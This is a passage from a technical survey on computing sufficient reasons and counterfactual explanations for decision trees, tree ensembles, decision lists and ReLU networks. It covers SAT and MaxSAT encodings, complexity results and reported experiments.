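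A reduction from Vertex Cover shows that trees can produce hard lists. Each node and each edge of a graph has its own feature. The tree tests the edge features in turn and outputs 1 if all of them are 0. At the first edge feature that is 1, it tests the two ends of that edge and outputs 0 if both are 0, and 1 otherwise. The input to explain has 0 for every edge feature and 1 for every node feature, so the tree outputs 1. Each edge gives one wrong leaf, whose list contains the edge feature and the edge's two ends. A cover with k nodes hits every list, so it gives a sufficient reason with k values. Conversely, if a sufficient reason with k values includes an edge feature, we can replace it with either end of the edge, because the edge feature is on only one list. The result is a cover with at most k nodes.

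Together with the fast walk that checks a proposed set, this reduction gives the NP-completeness result of Barceló and colleagues for trees.

### The encoding

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, turned this query into a CNF formula. For each feature i, a variable f_i is true if the explanation keeps that feature. For each node u, including the leaves, a variable r_u is true if some completion of the explanation reaches u. There are four groups of constraints:

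1. The root is reachable: (r_root).
2. At most k of the variables f_1 to f_n are true.
3. No leaf with the wrong output is reachable: (NOT r_u) for each such leaf.
4. Reachability passes down the tree. Suppose u tests feature i, its child s is on the branch that the input's value selects, and its child o is on the other branch. If u is reachable, so is s, and o is reachable exactly when feature i is open. In clauses, this is (NOT r_u OR r_s), (NOT r_u OR f_i OR r_o) and (NOT r_u OR NOT f_i OR NOT r_o).

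The second group limits the number of kept features, which is n minus the number of open ones. The paper's formal problem statement instead limits the number of open features to k. That must be a mistake, since the whole input has no open features and would always meet this limit.

For the loan tree and the input (1,1,1), the first group makes r_A true, and the third makes r_L2, r_L3 and r_L5 false. The fourth group includes these clauses:

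- for A: (NOT r_A OR r_B), (NOT r_A OR f1 OR r_C)
- for B: (NOT r_B OR f3 OR r_L2)
- for C: (NOT r_C OR f2 OR r_L3)

A is reachable, so B is too. Because L2 must not be reachable, the clause for B forces f3 to be true. The second clause for A becomes (f1 OR r_C), and the clause for C becomes (NOT r_C OR f2). Resolving these two clauses gives (f1 OR f2). The remaining clauses do not further restrict f1, f2 and f3, so the formula reduces to f3 AND (f1 OR f2), together with the bound k.

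For k = 1 the formula is unsatisfiable, because f3 must be true and so must f1 or f2. For k = 2 the solver can return f1 = 1, f2 = 0, f3 = 1. We turn this into an explanation by keeping the input's value wherever f_i is true and replacing the other values with "?". This gives (1,?,1), a house and an income. The other explanation with two values is (?,1,1), a guarantor and an income. For the refused applicant (0,0,0), the same steps give (f1 OR f3) AND (f2 OR f3), which is satisfiable for k = 1 by setting only f3 to true.

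The formula has O(nk + |T|) variables and clauses, where |T| is the size of the tree. The nk term comes from the bound, which Arenas and colleagues encode with a counter that Carsten Sinz published in 2005. The counter has a variable for each i and j that is true if the explanation keeps at least j of the first i features, and its clauses carry the count from one feature to the next. It takes 2nk + n − 3k − 1 clauses, or about 63,000 for images with 784 pixels and k = 40. The other groups of clauses total only about 2,000 for a tree with 500 leaves, so the counter makes up nearly all of the formula.

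Researchers have also designed query languages in which this is one of many questions that a user can ask about a tree.

### Results on handwritten digits

Arenas and colleagues tested the encoding on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They reduced every pixel to black or white and trained trees to recognize the digit 1. They used the solver CaDiCaL on a laptop to find smallest sufficient reasons. Each size and time in the table is an average over ten images.

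| Leaves | Accuracy | Pixels, output "1" | Time, output "1" | Pixels, output "not 1" | Time, output "not 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.8% | 17.0 | 1.24 s | 3.6 | 0.17 s |
| 300 | 99.3% | 31.2 | 1.60 s | 4.4 | 0.33 s |
| 500 | 99.3% | 43.6 | 2.61 s | 5.8 | 0.50 s |

The gap between the two outputs is large. A few white pixels away from the middle of the image are probably enough to rule out a 1, but guaranteeing a 1 means excluding every leaf that outputs "not 1". The times grow roughly linearly with the size of the smallest reason.

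Brute force would be much slower. There are more than 15 billion sets of four pixels, and an exhaustive search over sets of 40 is infeasible.

The order in which the solver tries values of k also matters. Binary search would start near k = 392, where the counter alone has over 600,000 clauses. Arenas and colleagues instead doubled k until the formula became satisfiable, then searched the remaining range. They also tried a MaxSAT solver, which directly minimizes the number of kept features, but it was slower in most cases.

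These results show that the encoding works on trees of realistic size, although they come from one dataset and few images. The paper includes explanations for larger trees, with 1,486 leaves for the digit 3 and 1,652 for the digit 9, but doesn't report how long they took to compute. It also doesn't compare the smallest reasons with those that deletion finds, so the experiments don't show how much solving the NP-hard problem shortens the explanations.

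### Reasons that hold for most completions

A sufficient reason must guarantee the same output for every completion, however strange. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues argue in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021) that this is too strict for images. Changing a small region of an image can often change a classifier's output, so a sufficient reason has to cover much of the image, even when the object in it is small. They also note that many popular explanation methods already use a weaker requirement, because they fill in the open features at random and estimate how often the output changes.

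The weaker notion uses a threshold δ between 0 and 1. A set of the input's values is a δ-sufficient reason if the model gives the original output on at least a fraction δ of the set's completions. When δ = 1, a δ-sufficient reason is an ordinary sufficient reason. For the applicant (1,1,1), income alone has four completions, and the model approves three of them. Income is therefore a 3/4-sufficient reason, although an ordinary sufficient reason needs two values.

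The share counts all completions equally, which is the same as setting each open feature by a fair coin flip. Real features are not distributed this way, and most completions of a partial image look like noise. A 0.95-sufficient reason can therefore fail on far more than 5% of the real images that match it. Arenas and colleagues leave other distributions to future work.

Lowering δ also breaks the deletion algorithm. Take a model with three features that outputs 0 exactly when two of them are 1, and explain the output 1 for the input (1,1,1). Arenas and colleagues list the share for every set of kept features:

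| Kept features | Share of completions with output 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| any one | 1/2 |
| any two | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

With δ = 5/8, deletion starts from the whole input and can't drop any value, because dropping any one would lower the share to 1/2. It returns all three values, although the empty set is also a 5/8-sufficient reason. Adding a value to a δ-sufficient reason can produce a set that isn't δ-sufficient, so checking that no single value can be dropped no longer proves that a reason is subset-minimal.

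No other fast algorithm is likely to replace deletion. Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds subset-minimal δ-sufficient reasons for decision trees when δ is part of the input. The proof centers on a problem about formulas whose clauses have at most two literals. The problem is to decide whether some of the variables in a given assignment can be set randomly instead without lowering the expected number of true clauses.

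This question is NP-hard by a reduction from Clique, the problem of finding k nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other. Each node becomes a variable with the value 1, and unsetting variables changes the expected fraction of true clauses. Unsetting two nodes with no edge between them lowers this fraction sharply. The clauses balance the other increases and decreases so that a set of unset nodes can avoid a net decrease only if it is a clique with at least k nodes. The formula then becomes a tree whose upper part uses new, open features to pick a clause at random and whose lower part evaluates that clause. The share of completions with output 1 therefore equals the expected fraction of true clauses. A further construction shows that a fast algorithm for subset-minimal reasons would answer the question.

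Finding a smallest δ-sufficient reason is also NP-hard, and this proof works for every fixed δ. For subset-minimal reasons, the paper leaves open whether the problem is hard for any fixed δ below 1.

### Counting completions inside a formula

Deciding whether a δ-sufficient reason with at most k values exists is still in NP for trees, so the query has a polynomial encoding. The formula now has to encode counting completions, which requires arithmetic on binary numbers.

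The variables f_i and the bound k are the same as before. A second set of variables records exactly how many features the explanation keeps. If it keeps j features, there are 2^(n−j) completions, and at least δ · 2^(n−j), rounded up, must have the right output. This minimum has only n + 1 possible values, so the encoder calculates them in advance and adds clauses that select the bits of the value for j. For the loan model with δ = 3/4, an explanation that keeps one feature has 4 completions, and at least 3 must have the right output.

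The formula counts the completions with the right output by adding up how many end at each leaf with that output. If the explanation keeps a value that conflicts with the path to a leaf, no completion ends there. Otherwise the number is 2 to the power of the number of open features that the path does not test, since each of these can take either value. In binary, this is a single 1 followed by zeros. Addition circuits sum these numbers, a comparison circuit checks the total against the target, and Tseitin's translation turns the gates into clauses.

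For income alone, (?,?,1), two completions end at L1, where x2 is free, and one ends at L4, where nothing is free. The total of 3 meets the target. An implementation that follows the paper's outline of the encoding would miscount here, because the outline counts the open features on the path instead. That would give 2 for L1 and 4 for L4, a total of 6, although only four completions exist. Arenas and colleagues correctly count the features off the path in the paper's proof that the smallest reason is hard to find for every δ.

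The encoding has O(n²|T| + nk) variables and clauses. With 784 pixels and a tree of 500 leaves, n²|T| is about 600 million, so Arenas and colleagues did not try the encoding on MNIST. They instead used 5 × 5 pixel images of a tall or wide rectangle. The table gives their averages over three tall rectangles. The last row uses the simpler encoding for δ = 1.

| δ | Pixels, 20 leaves | Time, 20 leaves | Pixels, 50 leaves | Time, 50 leaves |
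|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.11 s | 2.67 | 1.99 s |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.36 s | 4.33 | 6.11 s |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.67 s | 5 | 7.22 s |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1.55 s | 7 | 26.58 s |
| 0.95 | 3 | 1.41 s | 7.67 | 33.13 s |
| 1 | 3 | 0.03 s | 8.33 | 0.04 s |

Lowering δ shortens the explanations, but not by much until δ is well below 1. On the larger tree, going from δ = 1 to 0.95 shortens them by less than one pixel on average and takes about 750 times as long. The empty explanation for the smaller tree at δ = 0.6 is correct but useless, because it means only that the tree outputs "tall" for at least 60% of all possible images.

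The times rise with δ although the formulas don't get any larger, so the formulas must be harder to solve. This may be because they compare two long sums, and clause learning is poor at counting. A second set of results, for δ = 3/4, lists times between 3 and 30 seconds for trees with only 15 to 20 leaves. The time at 20 leaves is 6.9 seconds, roughly ten times as long as the table above would suggest. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

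### Special cases and approximation

A subset-minimal reason is easy to find when the tree is monotone, meaning that changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. The loan model is monotone. When a monotone model approves an input, keeping another 1 never lowers the share of completions that it approves, so deletion works again as long as a program can count those completions quickly. With δ = 3/4 and the input (1,1,1), deletion drops the house and the guarantor and keeps the income. Finding the smallest reason is still NP-hard on monotone trees for δ = 1.

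The problem is also easy for trees whose branches share few features. For each node, Arenas and colleagues count the features that the tree tests both below that node and elsewhere, and they call the largest such count the split number. The loan tree has split number 1, because only x3 appears in separate branches. If the split number is at most a fixed constant, an algorithm can find a smallest δ-sufficient reason in polynomial time. It works upwards from the leaves and stores, at each node, the best achievable share for every number of kept features and every choice of which shared features to keep.

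A small explanation, by contrast, is probably not enough to make the search easy. Arenas and colleagues note that their proofs rule out, under a standard assumption, any algorithm whose running time is polynomial apart from a factor that depends only on the explanation's size. *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* (Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider, 2026) shows that such an algorithm does exist if the factor depends instead on the number of positive leaves or the number of negative leaves, whichever is smaller. A tree that detects a rare condition might have thousands of leaves but only a few positive ones.

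Another option would be to accept a reason somewhat larger than the smallest. For δ = 1, a greedy algorithm can find one from the lists of blocking features. It repeatedly keeps the feature that blocks the most remaining wrong leaves, until every wrong leaf is blocked. By the standard bound for Set Cover, with 250 wrong leaves the result is at most about 6.5 times as large as the smallest reason.

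For δ below 1, *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) proves that even approximating the smallest size is hard, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2025), the journal version of the paper by Arenas and colleagues, adds results of this kind that its abstract describes as sharp. The 2022 abstract presented SAT solvers as a practical way to tackle these problems, but the 2025 abstract doesn't mention them.

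### When counting is hard

The probabilistic query stays in NP for trees only because a program can count completions by adding up leaves. A Boolean circuit has no leaves to add up, and deciding whether at least a share δ of the completions has the right output is itself hard. This problem is complete for PP, the class of yes/no problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of all possible certificates pass a fast check.

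Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for Boolean circuits and any fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a δ-sufficient reason with at most k values exists is NP^PP-complete. NP^PP is the class of problems NP would contain if the checking program could call an oracle for PP. The problem is in this class because one can guess a set of at most k features, add gates that move the threshold from δ to one half, and use the oracle to check whether a large enough share of the inputs that agree on those features get the same output.

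The hardness proof is a reduction from the problem of deciding whether we can set the first k variables of a CNF formula so that more than half of the assignments to the rest make the formula true. In that problem we choose the values freely, but an explanation can only keep or drop the values of a given input. The construction therefore gives each of the first k variables two copies, with 0 in one and 1 in the other, so that choosing which copy to keep amounts to choosing a value.

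Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time program with an oracle for PP can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. An NP^PP-complete query therefore has no polynomial encoding into SAT, and cannot be solved with a polynomial number of solver calls, unless the hierarchy collapses. For δ = 1, the query on circuits is only in Sigma-2, so relaxing the requirement makes the problem harder, even though it makes the explanations shorter.

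Counting is also an obstacle for models simpler than circuits. Barceló and colleagues show that counting the completions with output 1 takes polynomial time for trees but is #P-complete for perceptrons, that is, as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. Yet finding the smallest ordinary sufficient reason takes polynomial time for perceptrons but not for trees, unless P = NP. Whether trees or perceptrons are easier to explain therefore depends on whether the explanation has to hold for all completions or only for most of them.

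Sampling can replace the counting if the user accepts some imprecision. Wäldchen and colleagues consider a version of the query in which a program must accept sets with a share of at least δ and reject those below δ − γ, but may give either answer in between. For γ = 0.1, 220 random completions are enough to judge a given set correctly with a probability of at least two thirds, whatever the number of features, and repeating the test makes errors rarer. Finding a small set remains hard, even with this gap. Returning all n features guarantees a set within a factor of n of the smallest size, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve that factor to n^(1−α) for any α between 0 and 1.

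## Subset-minimal reasons for random forests, boosted trees and decision lists

A single decision tree tends to overfit its training data, so practitioners often combine many trees. In a random forest, each tree votes for an output, and the forest returns the majority vote. In boosted trees, each leaf has a numerical weight, and the model adds up the weights for each output. The deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason for a single tree in polynomial time, because one walk down the tree checks whether a set of values is sufficient. Walking each tree separately is not enough to check sufficiency for an ensemble, so a solver handles each check.

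### Checking a set of values on a forest

A set of values is insufficient for a single tree if a leaf with the wrong output is still reachable. For a forest, one completion must send most of the trees to wrong leaves. If one tree outputs a refusal only for applicants with a house and another only for applicants without one, each can output a refusal, but never for the same applicant.

Deciding whether a set of values is sufficient is still in coNP, as it is for any model that runs in polynomial time. The answer is still "yes" only if the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

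*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) shows that the query is also coNP-hard. The proof starts from a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an "or" of terms, each an "and" of literals. Each of the n terms gets a tree that outputs 1 exactly when the term is true, and another n − 1 trees always output 1. If some term is true, at least n of the 2n − 1 trees output 1, so the forest does too. If no term is true, only n − 1 trees output 1 and the forest outputs 0. For example, the loan model is (x1 AND x3) OR (x2 AND x3), so it becomes a forest of three trees, one of which approves every applicant. The empty set is a sufficient reason for the output 1 exactly when the DNF formula is true under every assignment, and deciding whether that holds is coNP-complete.

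### The encoding

Izza and Marques-Silva build a formula that is satisfiable if some completion gets a different output. It has five parts:

1. Features. A 0/1 feature gets one variable. For a numerical feature, the encoder collects every threshold in the forest and creates a variable for each interval between them. The exact value doesn't matter, since all values in an interval take the same branches.
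2. Paths. For each path in each tree, a clause makes the tree vote for the leaf's class if all the conditions on the path hold.
3. Votes. Each tree votes for exactly one class.
4. Majority. Some other class beats the original one.
5. Input. The values that the explanation keeps are assumptions.

The majority constraint is the difficult part. As with the bound k, listing the forbidden combinations takes too many clauses. Requiring at least 51 of 100 trees to vote for refusal would take about 10^29. Ji and Darwiche (2026) point out in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* that CNF formulas for majority are always exponentially large without extra variables.

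A sorting network avoids this. It consists of comparators, each of which takes two votes and outputs their "or" followed by their "and", so that a 1 comes before a 0. A fixed arrangement of comparators sorts all the votes, so the 51st output is 1 exactly when at least 51 votes are 1. A standard network for up to 128 votes has 1,471 comparators, which Tseitin's translation turns into fewer than 9,000 clauses. Izza and Marques-Silva use cardinality networks, which are similar but smaller.

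With more than two classes, the formula has to compare two vote counts. In a forest of M trees, a rival class B gets at least as many votes as the original class A exactly when the votes for B plus the number of trees that don't vote for A add up to at least M. If A wins ties, B needs a sum of at least M + 1 to beat it. Izza and Marques-Silva add variables that let the solver choose the rival, instead of writing a separate constraint for each one. Two constraints are enough for any number of classes, one for rivals that win ties against A and one for rivals that lose them.

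### The deletion algorithm with a solver

On a forest, the deletion algorithm calls a solver instead of walking down the tree. Each call assumes all the values still kept except the one being tested. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the algorithm drops that value; otherwise, it keeps it.

Take a forest of three trees with one test each, where tree i approves if xi = 1. The forest approves anyone who has at least two of a house (x1), a guarantor (x2) and an income (x3). Let ri be true if tree i votes for refusal. The formula has nine clauses:

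- for each tree: (xi OR ri), (NOT xi OR NOT ri)
- for a majority against the applicant: (r1 OR r2), (r1 OR r3), (r2 OR r3)

The input (1,1,1) takes three checks:

| Value to remove | Assumptions | Solver's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | x2 = 1, x3 = 1 | unsatisfiable | drop the house |
| x2 = 1 | x3 = 1 | satisfiable, by (0,0,1) | keep the guarantor |
| x3 = 1 | x2 = 1 | satisfiable, by (0,1,0) | keep the income |

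In the first check, the assumptions force r2 = r3 = 0, which contradicts (r2 OR r3). The algorithm returns x2 = 1 and x3 = 1, a guarantor and an income. Trying the features in another order can give either of the other two pairs.

With n features, the algorithm makes n calls. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives the same linear count for any model that a solver can represent. Unsatisfiable cores often reduce the number of calls, since the algorithm can drop every value outside the core at once.

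### One formula or a series of formulas

A set of values is a subset-minimal sufficient reason if it is sufficient and removing any single value makes it insufficient. The first condition is in coNP. The second is in NP because a certificate can list, for each value, one completion that changes the output once that value is removed. DP is the class of problems that require both an NP condition and a coNP condition to hold.

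Izza and Marques-Silva prove that deciding whether a set is a subset-minimal sufficient reason for a random forest is DP-complete. The corresponding problem for DNF formulas was already known to be DP-complete, and the construction with n − 1 extra trees extends that result to random forests.

The deletion algorithm produces evidence for both conditions. In the example, the "unsatisfiable" answer proves that the guarantor and the income are sufficient, and the inputs (0,0,1) and (0,1,0) prove that neither can be dropped. Checking a finished reason takes only two solver calls. One tests sufficiency. The other tests minimality, using a formula with a separate copy of the forest for each value in the reason. This formula is satisfiable if every copy has a completion with the wrong output.

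A single formula can't replace these two calls unless NP = coNP. Every problem in NP or coNP reduces to any DP-complete problem. If a DP-complete problem reduced to one formula whose satisfiability meant "yes", all of coNP would be in NP. If unsatisfiability meant "yes" instead, all of NP would be in coNP.

The theorem is about checking a given set, but finding a subset-minimal reason is also hard. If a model has the same output for every input, its only subset-minimal reason is the empty set. A fast program for finding reasons could therefore decide whether a DNF formula is always true.

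For each bound k, a single formula can check whether a forest has a counterfactual with at most k changes. The encoder keeps the clauses for the forest and replaces the assumptions with a bound on the number of changes. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) lists this query as NP-complete for tree ensembles. Checking whether a sufficient reason with at most k values exists is Sigma-2-complete for these ensembles, so a polynomial number of solver calls isn't enough unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

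If a query reduces to one formula, a single solver answer settles it. An algorithm with polynomially many solver calls guarantees a correct result once all the calls have finished, and limits the number and size of the formulas. Neither approach guarantees a short running time, because any call can take exponential time. If the solver runs out of time on the single formula, the user gets no answer, whereas the deletion algorithm can keep the value it was testing and move on. Its result is then still sufficient but may not be subset-minimal.

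### Results on random forests

Izza and Marques-Silva tested their encoding on 32 public datasets with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 26 classes. Each forest had 100 trees of depth 3 to 8, and the experiments ran on a dual-core laptop. The formulas had 2,922 to 44,523 variables and 4,710 to 88,696 clauses.

Izza and Marques-Silva compared their tool with Anchor, a heuristic explainer that samples variations of the input and looks for a small set of values that nearly always preserves the output. The table shows their averages for six of the datasets.

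| Dataset | Features | Classes | Clauses | "Satisfiable" answers | "Unsatisfiable" answers | Time, SAT | Time, Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banknote | 4 | 2 | 16,776 | 2 | 2 | 0.02 s | 0.19 s |
| spambase | 57 | 2 | 28,284 | 18 | 37 | 0.11 s | 6.18 s |
| sonar | 60 | 2 | 20,537 | 36 | 24 | 0.09 s | 23.02 s |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 88,696 | 8 | 5 | 1.15 s | 1.67 s |
| letter | 16 | 26 | 68,148 | 8 | 8 | 1.61 s | 2.48 s |
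| karhunen | 64 | 10 | 70,224 | 35 | 29 | 2.78 s | 28.15 s |

The datasets in the last three rows are the only ones where the SAT approach took more than a second on average, and all three have at least ten classes. The slowest single explanation took 14.64 seconds. Over all datasets, the SAT approach was faster than Anchor on 8,438 of 8,746 inputs, and Anchor took about 14 times as long on average.

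This comparison covers only speed, as Izza and Marques-Silva point out. Anchor doesn't guarantee its explanations, but it works without access to the trees.

The number of "satisfiable" answers from the solver also suggests how long the explanations are, because the deletion algorithm keeps one value for each such answer. The total number of answers, satisfiable and unsatisfiable, is roughly the number of features. If the tool used plain deletion, the average reason on the sonar data has 36 of the 60 values. A subset-minimal reason can therefore be quick to find but too long to help a person much.

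The experiments have two further limits. All the forests had 100 trees, so the results don't show how the time grows with the number of trees. Izza and Marques-Silva also had to change scikit-learn, the training library, because its forests average the trees' probability estimates instead of counting votes. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) presents a single encoding for majority votes, weighted votes and boosted trees.

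### Boosted trees and MaxSAT

In boosted trees, each class has its own trees, and the model predicts the class with the largest total weight. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues) gives an example with six small trees that identify species of iris. For a flower with a petal length of 1.4, the total for setosa is 0.72284. If the petal length stays fixed and the other features vary, that total doesn't change, while versicolor can reach at most 0.64125 and virginica stays at −0.41645. Petal length alone is therefore a sufficient reason for predicting setosa.

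Comparing sums of real numbers in CNF takes large formulas, so Ignatiev and colleagues make the comparison the objective of a MaxSAT solver instead. The hard clauses encode the trees and the kept values, and the soft clauses carry the leaf weights. For each rival class, the solver maximizes the rival's total minus the original class's total. If the maximum is negative for every rival, no completion changes the output. This test proves only that the set of kept values is sufficient, although Ignatiev and colleagues state that a set which passes it is a subset-minimal reason. The deletion algorithm makes the reason subset-minimal by running the test once for each value it tries to remove.

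Only the sign of the maximum matters, so the solver can stop before it finds the exact value. It also stores the unsatisfiable cores from earlier checks and reuses those that still apply. Cores also reduce the number of checks, which averaged three per explanation on a thyroid dataset with 21 features.

The experiments used 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features, and models with 50 trees per class, each at most 3 or 4 levels deep. The formulas had up to 10,183 variables and 102,611 clauses. Ignatiev and colleagues compared the method with Anchor and with an earlier encoding for an SMT solver, which combines SAT solving with arithmetic. The table gives the time per explanation.

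| Method | Shortest | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSAT | 0.001 s | 3.2 s | 41.8 s |
| Anchor | 0.38 s | 10.2 s | 507.9 s |
| SMT | 0.01 s | 16.7 s | 1,481.7 s |

MaxSAT was faster than SMT even though its formulas were much larger, and the gap widened on harder models. The longest SMT run was on a dataset with 11 classes, and therefore 550 trees. MaxSAT never took more than 41 seconds on that dataset. Its advantage over Anchor was less consistent. On the spambase data, Anchor averaged 6.7 seconds and MaxSAT averaged 10.1.

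### Decision lists and the enumeration of all reasons

A decision list is a sequence of rules, and the first rule whose conditions hold determines the output. The loan model can be written as a list with four rules:

1. If there is no income, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if there is a house, approve.
3. Otherwise, if there is a guarantor, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The first rule refuses the applicant (0,0,0) because of the missing income. The missing house and guarantor are also a sufficient reason, but a reader has to combine rules 1 and 4, which are far apart in the list, to see this.

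Decision lists are harder to explain than decision trees, although they look simpler. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, reduce SAT to deciding whether a list ever gives a certain output. Each clause of a CNF formula becomes a rule that rejects any input that makes the clause false, and the default rule accepts, so the list accepts exactly the inputs that satisfy every clause. They conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason for a decision list unless P = NP.

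In their encoding, a rule fires if its own conditions hold and no earlier rule's conditions do. The formula requires that no rule with the original output fires, and the input's values are the assumptions.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva also enumerated all subset-minimal reasons. Their algorithm relies on the fact that every sufficient reason shares a feature with every set of features that can together change the output. A MaxSAT solver finds a smallest set of features that shares one with each such set found so far, and a SAT solver checks whether the values of those features are sufficient. If they are, they form a subset-minimal reason, because without any one of them, the rest would share no feature with one of the known sets. The algorithm records the reason and excludes it from later proposals. If they aren't sufficient, the SAT solver returns values for the other features that change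 the output. This gives a new set of features that can change the output, which the algorithm shrinks until it is subset-minimal. The search ends when no proposal is left. For the forest of three one-test trees and the input (1,1,1), it would find all three pairs.

The experiments covered 360 decision lists with 6 to 2,055 rules, five lists for each of 72 datasets. The largest formula had nearly four million clauses, partly because Ignatiev and Marques-Silva chose a wasteful encoding for features with several values, to test how well the method scales. For each list, the program had 30 minutes to enumerate all the reasons for every input in the dataset, and it finished in time on all 360. The largest total for one list was 72,838 reasons, so the program found at least 40 per second for that list.

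Most inputs had only one subset-minimal reason, but for some datasets the average number per input was as high as 22.7. The average reason contained between 1 and 15.8 values, depending on the dataset. Sets of features that can change the output were smaller, averaging at most 2.8 features, so a person may find them easier to read than the reasons that guarantee the output.

Ji and Darwiche compile the whole forest into circuits without extra variables, from which a program can extract all subset-minimal reasons. They say that this takes more computation than a SAT encoding and that SAT and MaxSAT approaches can handle more trees. The extra computation makes most sense for a user who wants every reason.

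### Few large trees and many small trees

Bassan and colleagues examine whether the difficulty comes from the number of trees or from their size. They prove that several kinds of explanation can be computed in polynomial time when there are few trees, even if the trees are large. When there are many trees, explanations remain hard to compute even if every tree has constant size.

A program can check whether a set of values is sufficient by going through every combination of one leaf per tree and testing whether the paths are compatible with each other and with the kept values. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each have a million combinations, which is manageable, but a hundred trees with four leaves each have more than 10^60. The problem is already hard for trees with four leaves, because such a tree can represent a term with three literals, and deciding whether a DNF formula with such terms is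 always true is coNP-complete. A forest of one-test trees is an easy special case because each vote depends on a single feature, which makes the whole forest a perceptron.

For ensembles of perceptrons, by contrast, Bassan and colleagues prove that two are enough to make explanation hard. One perceptron can require a weighted sum to be at least t, and the other can require the same sum to be at most t. Finding an input that satisfies both means finding numbers that add up to exactly t, which is the NP-complete subset sum problem.

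In the worst case, reducing the number of trees should therefore help more than making each tree smaller. In practice, both seem to matter. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva report in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* that the SAT and MaxSAT methods often fail to scale as the number and depth of trees increase. Two of them helped develop those methods, and all three now propose ensembles of rules as a structurally simpler alternative.

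## Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons for neural networks

A neural network computes a sum at every neuron, whereas a tree ensemble adds up its trees' votes or weights once, at the end. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the result through a function. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A ReLU is active when its sum is positive and inactive otherwise.

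A small network can compute the loan model. It has a hidden neuron

h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

and approves an applicant if x3 − h is at least 0.5. For 0/1 features, h is 1 only when there is neither a house nor a guarantor, so the network makes the same decisions as before. It also accepts values in between, such as 0.6 for a guarantor who covers 60% of the loan.

Queries about counterfactuals and about whether a set of values is sufficient have polynomial SAT encodings for such networks. But solvers that handle sums directly often work better.

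### Why a hidden layer makes nearest counterfactuals hard

In a decision tree, the nearest counterfactual is easy to find. For each leaf with the other output, a program counts the features on which the leaf's path disagrees with the input. The smallest count is the number of changes needed.

Counterfactuals are also easy to find for perceptrons. The loan model is a perceptron, since it approves exactly when x1 + x2 + 2·x3 is at least 3. Flipping a feature changes this sum by the same amount whatever the other features are. Barceló and colleagues therefore rank the features by how far each flip moves the sum towards the other output, and flip the top k. For (1,1,1) the sum is 4. Removing the income lowers it to 2, so one change is enough.

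With a hidden layer, the effect of one change depends on the others. In the loan network, removing the house has no effect while there is a guarantor. Barceló and colleagues prove NP-hardness by reduction from Vertex Cover, turning Boolean circuits into networks. A NOT gate becomes ReLU(1 − x), and an AND gate with n inputs becomes ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)).

For Vertex Cover alone, one hidden layer is enough. Each edge between nodes u and v gets a neuron ReLU(1 − xu − xv), which has the same form as h and is 0 only if the edge has a chosen end. The network outputs 1 when all these neurons are 0. The argument also works for features between 0 and 1, because at least one end of every edge must still have a value above 0.

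The number of layers also matters when k is small. Barceló and colleagues analyse this with parameterized complexity, which separates the effect of k on the running time from the effect of the network's size. They use a hierarchy of complexity classes whose levels correspond to the depth of circuits made of majority gates. The query lies within level 10 for networks with six layers and is hard for level 11 for networks with 36 layers, so the deeper networks are strictly harder to query if the levels are all different. This worst-case result assumes weights with few digits.

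### One search for both queries

Both queries require searching for an input that changes the model's output. For a counterfactual, the search covers inputs within k changes of the original. For a sufficient reason, it covers all inputs that contain a given set of values. The set is sufficient if no such input changes the output, which is why checking sufficiency is coNP-complete while the counterfactual query is NP-complete. As in the loan example, both queries can use the same encoding of the model.

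Network verifiers are programs that prove properties of a network's output for all inputs in a region. The region usually contains every input whose features each differ from their original values by at most a small distance ε.

### The certificate for real-valued inputs

With real-valued features, there are infinitely many changed inputs, and a counterfactual might need too many digits to serve as a short certificate. We can avoid this problem with a certificate that records which features change, which class has the highest score, and, with one bit per ReLU, which ReLUs are active.

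These bits make the network linear. An active ReLU outputs its sum, which must be at least 0, while an inactive one outputs 0 and its sum must be at most 0. Linear programming can then determine in polynomial time whether some input within the allowed ranges meets all these conditions and gives the named class the highest output. If that output must be strictly highest, the linear program maximizes its margin over the next-highest output, and the maximum must be positive.

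For the refused applicant (0,0,0), suppose we guess that the house (x1) and the income (x3) change and that h is active. Then h = 1 − x1, and approval requires x1 + x3 ≥ 1.5, which holds when both features are set to 0.75. No single change is enough, because the network never approves an applicant without an income, and changing only the income leaves h at 1, which is too high for approval.

A network with m ReLUs has at most 2^m patterns of active and inactive neurons. Checking every pattern takes about a million linear programs for 20 ReLUs and more than 10^19 for 64. The computation time for a query therefore depends more on the number of ReLUs that could still be either active or inactive than on the number of features. Most of the methods below are designed to reduce that number of ReLUs.

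### Encoding a neuron in clauses

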